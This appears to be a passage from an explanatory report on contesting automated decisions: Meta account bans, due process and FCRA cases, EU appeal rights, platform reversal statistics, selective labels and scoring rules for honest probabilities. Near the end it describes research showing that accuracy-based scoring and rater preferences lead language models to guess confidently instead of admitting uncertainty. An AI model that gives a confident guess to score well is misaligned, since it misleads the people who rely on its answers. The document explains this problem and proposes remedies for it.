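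Some of these errors occur because an account was hacked. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. Meta restored them only after the New York Times intervened. The violation was correctly linked to her account but wrongly attributed to her. Because a post alone can't show who wrote it, and a guilty user could also claim to have been hacked, a reviewer needs evidence such as a login from an unfamiliar device or a password change shortly before the post.

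No one knows how many bans were wrong. By July 2026 more than 60,000 people had signed a petition for explanations and human review, but anyone can sign, including users who were rightly banned. Meta has denied a wider problem. It was also tackling real abuse, and in 2025 announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. A missed abuser can do terrible harm, which is a good reason to hide suspicious material and suspend the account immediately, but a much weaker reason to make the ban permanent before someone has checked who posted the material and what it shows.

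Meta says its newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes and catch 10% more violations than human staff. It says its older tools were responsible for all five bans the New York Times asked about. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and handle more slang. It also says people still make the final decision on appeals against account closures, but users who received rejections within seconds doubt that anyone read their appeals.

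If the 13% reduction applies to wrongful strikes, it would cut errors in the earlier example from 1 to 0.87 per 1,000 posts, and the chance of wrongful closure for someone with 2,000 posts from about 5.3% to 3.2%. But Meta's figure doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes fall on the same people. Human reviewers may disagree about an unfamiliar phrase, so its author gets a strike only some of the time, while a single model may misread it every time. That consistency would also make the fault easier to correct once Meta found it. Better coverage of dialects and slang may well reduce this clustering of mistakes, but Meta would need to publish how many accounts it closes by mistake, and whose they are, to show that it had.

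## Contesting a judgment: evidence, rights and results

A user whom Meta bans by mistake can appeal, but it is hard to write a convincing appeal without knowing what Meta thinks happened. To contest a judgment, a person needs evidence that it is wrong and a decision-maker who has to consider that evidence.

### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines a wrong decision by the decision-maker's own aims. For a school that wants to punish the students who cheated and nobody else, the *normatively correct* decision is to accuse a student if she cheated and leave her alone if she didn't.

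The school can't observe cheating directly. It relies on measured features *x*, such as how closely a student's answers match somebody else's. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that a student with those features cheated, and let τ be the school's threshold. The *epistemically correct* decision is the one that the features justify:

accuse if *p*(*x*) > τ

In practice, the school has only a program's estimate of *p*, and the recorded features may contain mistakes, so its decision can differ from the epistemically correct one. "Normatively" doesn't mean "morally" here. Someone who thinks students should be free to use AI in exams disagrees with the school's aims, which is a different complaint.

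Suppose a program puts the probability that a student copied in a take-home exam at 56%, and her school accuses anyone above 50%, a low threshold chosen for simplicity. If she didn't copy, the accusation is normatively wrong, but it could still be epistemically correct if most students with answers like hers did copy. Conversely, a school that accuses a real cheat on flimsy evidence is normatively correct but epistemically wrong.

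### What an explanation of the program can show

Researchers have developed several methods for explaining a model's decisions. A *counterfactual explanation* gives a small change to someone's data that would have reversed the decision. LIME, a common method, varies the data slightly many times and fits a straight line to the model's outputs, which shows whether each feature pushed the output up or down. Anchors looks for a few conditions that almost guarantee the same decision.

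These methods can expose strange behaviour. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German credit records and found that it rejected one applicant for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382, even though asking for more money shouldn't make a borrower safer. But the model was poor because they had deliberately overfitted it by letting it grow without limit. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time.

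Even so, the oddity doesn't show that the applicant deserved the loan. Perhaps rejecting the smaller loan was correct, and the mistake would have been to approve the larger one.

The same point holds for the student in a version of their mathematical counterexample. Suppose the program measures similarity from 0 to 1, and the true probability of copying equals the similarity. Up to 0.5, the program estimates the probability by doubling the similarity. Above 0.5, a fault makes it subtract twice the similarity from 2 instead. The student's recorded similarity is 0.72, so her estimate is 2 − 1.44, or 56%. If her similarity had been 0.76, the estimate would have been 48% and the school would have left her alone.

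A counterfactual explanation would reveal this, and LIME would show suspicion falling as similarity rises, which is absurd. But the true probabilities are 72% and 76%, so on this record the school should accuse students with either score. The program's mistake is to clear the student with 0.76. Such a fault is a good reason to examine the program, but Freiesleben and colleagues don't think it is enough to overturn a particular decision, because most models make errors somewhere.

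### Evidence that can overturn a decision

They identify three kinds of evidence that can. One is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. The school could train its program 20 times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random numbers that training starts from. All 20 versions might be about equally accurate overall, yet 12 might accuse the student and 8 clear her. If the features justify an accusation, 8 versions are wrong about her, and if they don't, 12 are. Either way, a program produced like this has an estimated chance of at least 40% of misjudging her:

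chance of misjudging her ≥ the smaller of the share of models that accuse her and the share that clear her

This disagreement is a good reason not to rely on the program alone. It doesn't mean that she is 40% likely to be innocent or show which models are right. Agreement wouldn't prove much either, because all 20 models learned from the same records and could share a mistake. Small samples also tend to understate disagreement. If the models really split evenly, the smaller side in a sample of 20 would average about 41%, not 50%. The school should sample the models at random without looking at her case, or it could pick ones that agree with it.

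Finding an error in the data can be more decisive. Suppose the student sees her file and discovers that the "other student's" answers are her own early draft, which she uploaded from a second account. Without that match, her highest similarity to anyone else is 0.2, and the program's estimate falls to 40%. The school can hardly object, because it would have to question the program it used to accuse her. To make this argument, she needs to see her data and find out what the program would have concluded from the correct data. Freiesleben and colleagues call the ability to run such tests *what-if access*. An error that doesn't change the result, such as a misspelled middle name, wouldn't help her.

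Suppose instead that the match with another student is real. The student might have *overruling evidence*, which the program did not use, such as a version history that shows her writing the answers over three days. If 40% of honest students could produce such a history, but only 2% of copiers could fake one, it would cut the odds of copying to a twentieth of what they were, and the probability would fall from 56% to 6%. If she had no version history, the probability would rise only to about 68%, because most honest students don't have one either. A school that treated a missing version history as a confession would repeat Michigan's mistake with unanswered questionnaires.

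Freiesleben and colleagues regard overruling evidence as the strongest of the three because it comes closest to showing what the student did. They also offer a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof works for a 50% threshold but not for every threshold. Suppose a school with a 90% threshold accuses 100 students who are each 91% likely to have copied, so about 9 are innocent. New evidence raises the probability to 99% for 20 of them and lowers it to 89% for the other 80. The school now accuses only the 20, which spares nearly all the innocent students but lets about 71 cheats go, so the expected number of errors rises from about 9 to about 71. But if a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, the total harm falls from 81 units to 73, and reducing harm was the reason for the high threshold.

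This account of contestability assumes that the school wants to know the truth. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict, but the law provides some answers.

### Notice and hearings in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government to take people's property without due process. As Gilman explains, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that welfare benefits are a form of property, so an agency has to give notice and a hearing before it ends them. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court set out how to decide what other cases require. A court weighs three factors:

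1. the private interest that the government's action affects
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and the likely value of extra safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

The Court ruled against George Eldridge, whose disability benefits had been stopped without a prior hearing. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need, that the decisions are usually based on reliable medical reports, and that he could get a full hearing and back pay later.

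California's decision to stop unemployment payments would be harder for the government to defend. The claimants were out of work, so they had a strong interest in being paid. At least 55% of the stoppages were mistakes, and checking identities before stopping payments was an obvious safeguard. The government had an interest in not paying thieves while it checked.

Suppose each claim was worth $300 a week and the state gave two weeks' notice. If 45% of the flagged claims were fraudulent, waiting would cost the state an average of $270 per flagged claim. Waiting would be worthwhile if a wrongful stoppage harmed each honest claimant by more than about $490, which seems likely when someone loses several weeks of their main income. This assumes that honest claimants could all prove their identity in time and that the thieves couldn't. Judges don't usually do this calculation, and they might give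 the state more leeway in a pandemic, but the test compares the same things as the earlier formula for the value of a check.

A notice is of little use if it doesn't explain the decision. *Position* (Rane, 2025) describes *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about a statistical tool that Idaho's health department used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The department had discarded more than half of its data and built the tool from 733 records. It estimated that the tool would give 15% of people too little. The court rejected the department's argument that the details were a trade secret. It also found that the notices made it very difficult for people to tell why their budgets had fallen, so they couldn't challenge the cuts effectively. People accused of fraud need reasons at least as much as these people, who hadn't been accused of anything.

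Rane goes further, arguing that AI can't currently guarantee due process and shouldn't make decisions that require it, because even the developers of a modern AI model can't fully explain why it reached a decision. This claim seems too strong to apply to every accusation. The student could prove that the program had matched her work with her own draft even if she didn't understand how it worked. But Rane's argument is convincing when the model's output is the only reason an agency can give, since the accused person then has nothing specific to answer. An agency avoids this problem if it can say, for instance, that a named employer reported paying the claimant in March.

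Hearings also help only the people who have them. Gilman cites figures showing that 44.8% of people accused of food stamp fraud nationwide waive their right to a hearing, as do 67% in Colorado. Some who waive it are presumably guilty, but most claimants have no lawyer, and many may not realise they could win.

Suing afterwards is harder still. In one of the Michigan cases, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, only four plaintiffs remained after years of litigation. The appeals court thought it made no sense to let a program make fraud findings that depend on a claimant's intent. It still ruled for the state officials in 2023, because they hadn't violated clearly established rights. It reasoned that the findings led the state to collect past payments, not to end current benefits. A claimant may therefore have weaker protection against a demand for thousands of dollars than against losing current benefits.

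Scholars disagree about how much individual hearings can achieve. Aziz Huq argues that a hearing officer is unlikely to notice a flaw in the training data and couldn't fix it, so he prefers better design and lawsuits that challenge whole systems. Danielle Citron wants agencies to release source code and judges to learn how technology fails. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend an individual right to contest decisions, partly because it respects people's dignity. Gilman finds their view of real hearings too optimistic but wants both design rules and hearings. The Michigan cases support her. A hearing exposed the hearsay against Carmelita Colvin, but tens of thousands of hearings would have been a very slow way to discover that the agency was averaging people's wages.

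### Disputing a background report

Due process restrains only the government, so people who want to challenge a private background check rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The Act requires companies that compile consumer reports to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". If someone disputes an entry, the company must investigate, normally within 30 days.

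According to Fisher Phillips, an employer must tell an applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant over the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of their rights. This gives the applicant a chance to correct a mistake while they can still get the job, although the law doesn't require the employer to hold the job open until the investigation ends. *Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting* (Romero, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that a report listed the same charges twice and that she had to leave the same day.

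The duty of accuracy can apply to software faults. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) concerns a coding error that allegedly changed some people's credit scores for about three weeks in 2022. The plaintiffs argued that the credit reporting agency had failed to follow reasonable procedures. The $100 million settlement doesn't establish that they were right, but it gives other companies a strong reason to test their code.

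Courts have been less receptive to complaints that true entries create a false overall impression. In July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a woman whose report showed both a discharged bankruptcy and a mortgage balance of $145,952. She said the combination was misleading, but the court held that she hadn't alleged a factual inaccuracy, according to Orrick's *Seventh Circuit affirms dismissal of FCRA claim over reported mortgage debt* (2026).

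Plaintiffs in federal court must also show concrete harm, which most of Sergio Ramirez's fellow plaintiffs failed to do. In February 2026 a New York judge applied this rule to a woman who said a defaulted student loan on her credit report wasn't hers. She hadn't applied for credit because she thought it would be futile, and the judge dismissed her case because no third party had received the report (Orrick's *Judge dismisses FCRA credit reporting dispute, rejects ‘futility exception’* (2026)). State courts may be more open to such cases. Fliegel and Simons (2026), in *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement*, report that California's appeal courts disagree about whether plaintiffs need a concrete injury.

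### AI-built files on job applicants

It is unclear whether these duties also cover the profiles that AI companies build to rank job applicants. The leading case began in January 2026, when two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring platform Eightfold AI. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) describes their claim that the company gathers data from sources such as social media profiles and sells large employers tools for ranking candidates. The profiles allegedly contain labels such as "team player" and "introvert" (Akin Gump, 2026).

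National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse Eightfold of scoring applicants from zero to five without the disclosures that the law requires for consumer reports. They also say that low scorers were rejected before any human saw their applications. They don't argue that the rankings are biased. If a court agrees that the profiles are consumer reports, applicants could see them and dispute mistakes.

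Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the law doesn't cover supplying software that employers use internally to analyse information from the applicants themselves (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). A similar argument worked for LinkedIn. A judge rejected a claim that its "reference searches", which helped employers find people who had worked with an applicant, were consumer reports (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015)). LinkedIn's users had supplied their work histories for others to see. The comparison is weaker if Eightfold collects information that applicants never gave it, as the plaintiffs allege.

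Federal guidance used to favour the plaintiffs, but regulators withdrew it in 2025 (Rumage, 2026, *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work*). In October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the case as a test of whether the law applies. In June, a court allowed claims against another hiring company, Workday, to proceed under California's discrimination law (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the law at issue here applies, and claims under the California law don't give every applicant a right to correct their file. Gilman notes that companies selling fraud-detection tools to governments also deny that they are consumer reporting agencies.

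Even a victory over Eightfold might help applicants only with factual errors. An applicant could correct a wrong graduation date, but it would be much harder to prove that the label "introvert" is inaccurate.

### Rights in the European Union

European law gives people more ways to obtain evidence, mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms.

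| Provision | What a person can get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A copy of their data and, for automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic | Other people's rights, including trade secrets, can restrict it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a right to contest the decision | The decision must be solely automated and have legal or similarly serious effects |
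| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | It covers only certain high-risk systems |
| DSA, Article 17 | Specific reasons for a restriction, including the facts and any use of automation | Bulk deceptive advertising is exempt |
| DSA, Article 20 | A free internal appeal for at least six months, which the platform can't decide by automation alone | The smallest platforms are exempt |
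| DSA, Article 21 | Review by a certified independent body | Its decisions aren't binding |

Article 22 would be easy to avoid if one company could produce a score and another could claim to make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA said it only supplied the number. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a contractor that produces fraud scores, if an agency almost always follows them.

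*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, involved a woman whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had actually used her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

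That resembles a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues argue can't by itself show that a decision was wrong. It can still help someone who already knows that a figure in her file is false, by showing whether the figure affected the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably also gives people what-if access and information about disagreement between models. This is their reading of the law, and they acknowledge that training several models and responding to everyone's evidence could be costly.

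In the EU, the accused student could use Article 15 to obtain her data, which might reveal the mix-up with her draft. Article 22 would help her only if no teacher had really made the decision. This limit is awkward because human reviewers often fail to catch a program's mistakes. Article 86 doesn't have that limit, and the AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that detect cheating during tests. But the list doesn't cover systems that moderate ordinary posts, and its entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 86 might not help a bank customer in Mr M's position.

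The GDPR and DSA rights apply in December 2026, but it is less certain whether Article 86 does. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, together with the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed to postpone those duties, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027 for most systems on the list. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so a school could argue that Article 86 doesn't yet cover its program.

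The Commission has also proposed to let organisations refuse GDPR access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. That could affect people who use these requests to gather evidence for a dispute, but they keep the existing right until the proposal becomes law.

### How often platforms reverse their decisions

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the DSA's internal appeals, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. If a person had spent five minutes on each appeal, handling them all would have required about 4,000 full-time staff for two years. The largest companies could afford that, but they might understandably spend less time on each appeal.

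The share of appeals that succeed can't be taken as the error rate of all moderation decisions, because people choose which decisions to contest. Suppose a platform makes 10,000 decisions, users appeal 100 of them, and 30 of the appeals succeed. Even if the platform decided every appeal correctly, the total number of errors could be anything from 30 to 9,930. The error rate would be 0.3% if everyone with a good case appealed, but it could be 20% or more if most of them gave up or never knew they could appeal.

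A platform can also decide an appeal wrongly, by restoring a harmful post to save time or rejecting a good appeal after a careless review. Even so, the nearly 50 million reversals show that many users had something to gain by appealing.

Users who lose an internal appeal, or skip it, can go to an independent body. One of the largest is Appeals Centre Europe, which takes cases about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Threads. Its *Transparency Report* covers more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026.

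| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

In a default decision, the user wins because the platform didn't send the content in time, so the result doesn't show whether the user broke a rule. In cases where the centre saw the content, it disagreed with platforms 59% of the time. Counting defaults as platform errors would raise that figure to 88%.

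The 59% combines two kinds of mistake. The centre overturned 52% of the decisions to remove posts and 63% of the decisions to leave reported posts up. For posts that users had reported for violence and crime, it overturned 75% of the decisions to leave them up. These percentages show that an appeals system can correct both kinds of error if both the targets of abuse and the people accused of it can use the system. They don't show that platforms wrongly leave up more posts than they wrongly remove, because people who complain to the centre are likely to have unusually strong cases.

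Meta estimates that about 9% of its removals on Facebook are mistakes, while the centre overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed. Both figures could be accurate, since the first covers removals in general and the second covers only the few that users took to an outside body. The centre may also apply Meta's rules differently than Meta does.

### Appeals against account suspensions

The evidence on suspended accounts is much thinner. Users sent the centre more than 14,000 requests about them, over 5,000 of which fell within its scope. It had reviewed the content in fewer than 150 cases by the end of March 2026, and it overturned 35% of those.

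| Platform | Suspensions overturned | Suspensions upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 25 (45%) | 31 (55%) |
| Instagram | 6 (30%) | 14 (70%) |
| TikTok | 14 (25%) | 42 (75%) |

Even a random sample this small would leave the 35% uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, and this sample isn't random, because the platforms determine which content reaches the centre. A platform that sent only its strongest cases would make its suspensions look more accurate than they are. The reviewed cases are about 3% of the eligible ones, so the share of all eligible suspensions that the centre would have overturned could be almost anything.

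The centre asks platforms for the last post that led to the suspension. Some reply that they can't find it, even when the user has supplied everything the platform had agreed was needed to identify it. Others send only the short biography from the user's profile. Some argue, incorrectly according to the centre, that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeated violations.

The centre also doesn't accept cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Athenia Rodney, whose account hackers had used, could therefore not have taken her case there, and neither could the parents and teachers whom Meta wrongly accused of child exploitation, one of the most damaging accusations a platform can make. There are good reasons to restrict who handles illegal images of children, but a specialised reviewer could examine such cases without sending the images to an ordinary dispute body.

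Winning a dispute often changes nothing. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, uses data from User Rights, another dispute body, to measure how often complainants got what they wanted. The share was 69% at TikTok and 53% at LinkedIn, but below 7% at Meta's platforms. Some of the authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation services, so both groups benefit if platforms take the system seriously. The difference between TikTok and Meta is too large for this interest to explain, although the two companies may have faced different kinds of complaint.

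User Rights says that in 84.4% of its concluded cases, the platform's decision was unjustified. That figure depends heavily on missing evidence. Where platforms were supposed to supply restricted content, User Rights decided 66% of cases without the necessary information, nearly always for the complainant. When it could examine the substance of a case, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time.

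The system works better when a platform reconsiders early. User Rights forwards the complainant's explanation to the platform at the start, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform reversed its decision without waiting for a ruling. This happened in more than half of cases at one platform and in about 2% at another. The user's explanation can provide evidence for overturning the decision that the original moderator may never have seen.

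### Disclosure and evasion

A common objection to fuller disclosure is that guilty people can appeal too, and would learn how to avoid detection. If the school let students query its program without limit, a student who had copied an answer could reword it until the estimate fell below 50%. A fraudster who learned exactly which payments a bank's system flags could make slightly different ones. Companies also worry about competitors, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that giving people their complete data and what-if access may expose proprietary information.

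This is a strong objection to publishing the details of a detection system but a weak one to telling people what they are accused of. The student needs to know which document her answers supposedly matched, which would tell her very little about how to fool the program next time. Mr M needed to know which payment the other bank had reported. What-if access is riskier, but an organisation could limit it to a few corrections for which the person has proof. The DSA also lets platforms withhold reasons from people who send deceptive advertising in bulk.

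Some evidence needs to stay secret, such as the name of a frightened witness. An independent reviewer can examine it on the person's behalf. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment applies this approach to trade secrets by requiring the company to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. The reviewer could also test the program, for example by checking whether equally good models disagree about the case.

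A reviewer can't replace the accused person entirely, because she may be the only one who knows the innocent explanation. Nobody who saw the student's file would have guessed that the second account was hers. British courts face the same problem in some national security cases, where a lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence withheld from the accused person. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that people subject to control orders must still learn enough about the allegations to give that lawyer effective instructions. A similar rule would suit automated accusations. The person would always be told the accusation and the substance of the evidence, and the reviewer would see the methods.

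Poor record-keeping may partly explain why platforms send so little to Appeals Centre Europe. Eder and colleagues say that some platforms struggle to track a moderation decision from start to finish. Platforms could save the post, the rule and the reasons together when they suspend an account, which would also help them provide the detailed reasons that the Oversight Board wants users to receive. Fear of evasion doesn't explain the problem, because the centre is an independent reviewer and asks for the user's own post, which reveals nothing about how the platform found it.

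Platforms also lose little by staying silent, since a default decision doesn't bind them. Making every default decision binding would give them a strong incentive to reply, but it would also reinstate some dangerous users because a platform had lost their files. It would be safer to reinstate by default only people accused of minor violations. For accusations of serious violence or abuse, a regulator could fine the platform for each missing file and keep the account closed until someone has reviewed the evidence.

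## Training systems to withhold judgment

When somebody ignores a letter or doesn't appeal, the resulting decision stays in the files, and the next system may learn from it. Developers train such systems on *labels*, the recorded outcomes of past cases, such as "fraud" or "no fraud". If assumptions are recorded as facts in the labels, the system will learn them as facts. How developers score the system's answers is also important, since some scoring methods reward a confident guess.

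### What the labels leave out

An agency usually has fraud labels only for the people it chose to investigate. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A judge wants to know whether a defendant would return to court if released, but if the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

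The worst way to handle missing labels is to count everyone without one as innocent. Suppose 10% of claimants in each of two districts have broken a rule. Officials check half the claimants in the first district and a twentieth in the second, so they find violations by 5% and 0.5% of claimants. A model that treated unchecked people as innocent would rate the first district as ten times as risky, although the districts differ only in the share of claimants checked.

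Training only on people whom officials checked would solve the problem in this example if the officials chose whom to check at random within each district. But an official may open a case because a claimant sounded nervous on the telephone, and the data won't include the call. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines cases where decision-makers have information that is missing from the data, and there it can only place an algorithm's performance within a range. An exact figure requires assuming that officials chose more or less at random among people with the same recorded features, and that every kind of person had some chance of being chosen.

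That second assumption often fails. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the usual corrections for unrepresentative samples often don't work here, even if the data contain everything the officials knew. A common correction gives extra weight to checked people who resemble the unchecked ones, which is impossible if officials never check, say, pensioners. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in some of the missing outcomes with experts' judgments in cases where the experts consistently agree. This is sensible if the experts are right, but they may agree because they share a prejudice.

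Missing labels also affect testing. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decision process the system is supposed to improve. An agency can obtain some of these labels by checking people at random.

Even the labels that exist may be wrong. HMRC's "ineligible" label for Child Benefit covers families that emigrated and families that never replied to its letters. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC at first invited people in the pilot to telephone interviews, but stopped because few attended. Suppose 30% of eligible families who have recently moved house within Britain miss the letter, compared with 5% of other eligible families. A model trained on the resulting labels would treat a recent move within Britain as strong evidence of emigration.

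Labels that nobody appealed have a similar weakness. Suppose officials make 1,000 findings of fraud, 300 of them wrong, and a fifth of the wrongly accused appeal and win. The agency corrects 60 labels. If it treats the other 940 as confirmed, it will believe that 6% of its findings were wrong, when 240 of the remaining labels (26%) are false. If people with lawyers appeal more often, most of the remaining false labels will belong to people without lawyers, and the model may learn to associate people like them with fraud.

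An agency can reduce these problems by recording how each case ended, for example with a payslip that proved the wages, an admission, no reply or a successful appeal. Developers could then train only on outcomes that rest on evidence. But those cases may be unusually clear, so a model trained only on them could be too confident about the rest.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

During training, a program adjusts the model to improve a numerical score. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the person did it and 0 if not:

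Brier score = (*q* − *y*)²

If a model states a probability *q* that a person did something, its *logarithmic score* is −ln(*q*) if the person did it and −ln(1 − *q*) if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the model examines people whose true probability of guilt is 60%. The table compares its scores for stating 60% and 95%.

| Stated probability | Brier score if guilty | Brier score if innocent | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
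|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.36 | 1.23 |

The bolder figure scores better when the person is guilty, but it scores so much worse on the 40% who are innocent that its average is worse. If the true probability is *p* and the model reports *q*, the average Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The model can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a score *proper* if reporting the true probability gives the best average result, and both of these scores are proper.

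The Brier score and the logarithmic score penalize confident errors differently. If a model gives an innocent person a 99.9% probability of guilt, the Brier score is just under 1, but the logarithmic score is 6.9, and it would be infinite if the model gave a probability of 100%. This heavier penalty usefully discourages false certainty, but it also lets a few wrong labels have a large effect on training.

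Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, gives no such incentive. In this example, a model that says "guilty" is right 60% of the time, whether it would have stated 60% or 95% confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how accuracy scoring encourages language models to guess. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

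Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Many facts about private individuals are like this, so a system that judges people should take such facts from their files rather than its memory.

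The proposed remedy is to tell the model a confidence target *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 75% means a penalty of 3 points, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9. A penalty of 10, which matches Blackstone's ratio, gives the 91% threshold derived earlier. Kalai and colleagues think it impractical to base penalties on real harms, since these vary with the user and the task. This should be easier for an agency that uses a model for one kind of accusation, because the agency needs to estimate those harms anyway to set its threshold.

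Feedback from people can undo some of this training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate a model's answers during training often prefer confident ones, so the model may learn to sound sure. Better scoring also can't correct wrong labels. If officials label 60% of a group as fraudsters but only 40% are, a model trained on those labels scores best by estimating the fraud rate at 60%.

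### Deciding when to decline

A model that states good probabilities still needs a rule for when to give no verdict. The best known is *Chow's rule*, after the computer scientist C. K. Chow. Let a wrong verdict cost 1 and let declining cost *d*. If the most likely answer has probability *p*, giving it costs 1 − *p* on average, so the rule is:

decline if *p* < 1 − *d*

If declining is a fifth as bad as giving a wrong answer, the system should decline whenever its best answer is less than 80% likely to be right. In the earlier benefits example, the most likely explanation for the woman's undeclared wages was an honest mistake, at 50%, so the system should decline to choose one.

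When the two kinds of error have different costs, the rule needs two limits. Let *p* now be the probability of guilt:

act if *p* > 1 − *d*/C_FP

clear the person if *p* < *d*/C_FN

Between the two thresholds, the system declines to judge and a person reviews the case. In the earlier example of pausing payments, a false positive cost $600 and a false negative cost $400. If a review costs $60 and always finds the right answer, the agency should pause payments above 90%, clear people below 15% and review everyone else. Without reviews, it would have paused payments for anyone above 60%.

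Chow's rule is guaranteed to minimize average loss only if the system's probabilities are right. A system that assigns a 95% probability when the correct figure is 60% will seldom decline to judge.

In *selective classification*, developers evaluate the same choice across many cases. They compare *coverage*, the share of cases the system decides, with the error rate among those cases. Suppose a calibrated system reads 1,000 files, and its best answer is 95% likely to be correct in 400 of them, 80% in 300 and 60% in the other 300.

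| Files the system decides | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Error rate among decided files |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 200 | 20% |
| Those where it is at least 80% sure | 70% | 80 | 11% |
| Those where it is 95% sure | 40% | 20 | 5% |

Developers can choose the cutoff using labelled files that the model hasn't seen. With enough files, they can be confident that the error rate will stay below a limit, as long as future files come from the same population. But the limit applies to the average error rate, so the rate for some groups can be higher. For example, the 5% in the last row could be the average of a 2% error rate for 333 people with steady wages and a 20% error rate for 67 people with irregular wages.

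Coverage alone doesn't show whether the system declined the right cases. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) uses measures that also account for what the model would have answered if it hadn't abstained. In the table, declining the 300 least certain files avoids 120 wrong verdicts and gives up 180 right ones. The system therefore avoids 60% of its errors, but only 40% of its refusals prevent an error.

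*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible verdicts. A developer who wants the set to contain the true verdict 90% of the time could take 99 past cases with known verdicts and note the probability the model assigned to each true verdict. The tenth lowest of these probabilities becomes the cutoff, and for a new case the system lists every verdict with at least that probability. If the cutoff is 15%, the set for the woman with undeclared wages contains honest mistake (50%), agency error (25%) and fraud (20%), but not another person's act (5%). An official who sees three explanations knows that the record is inconclusive.

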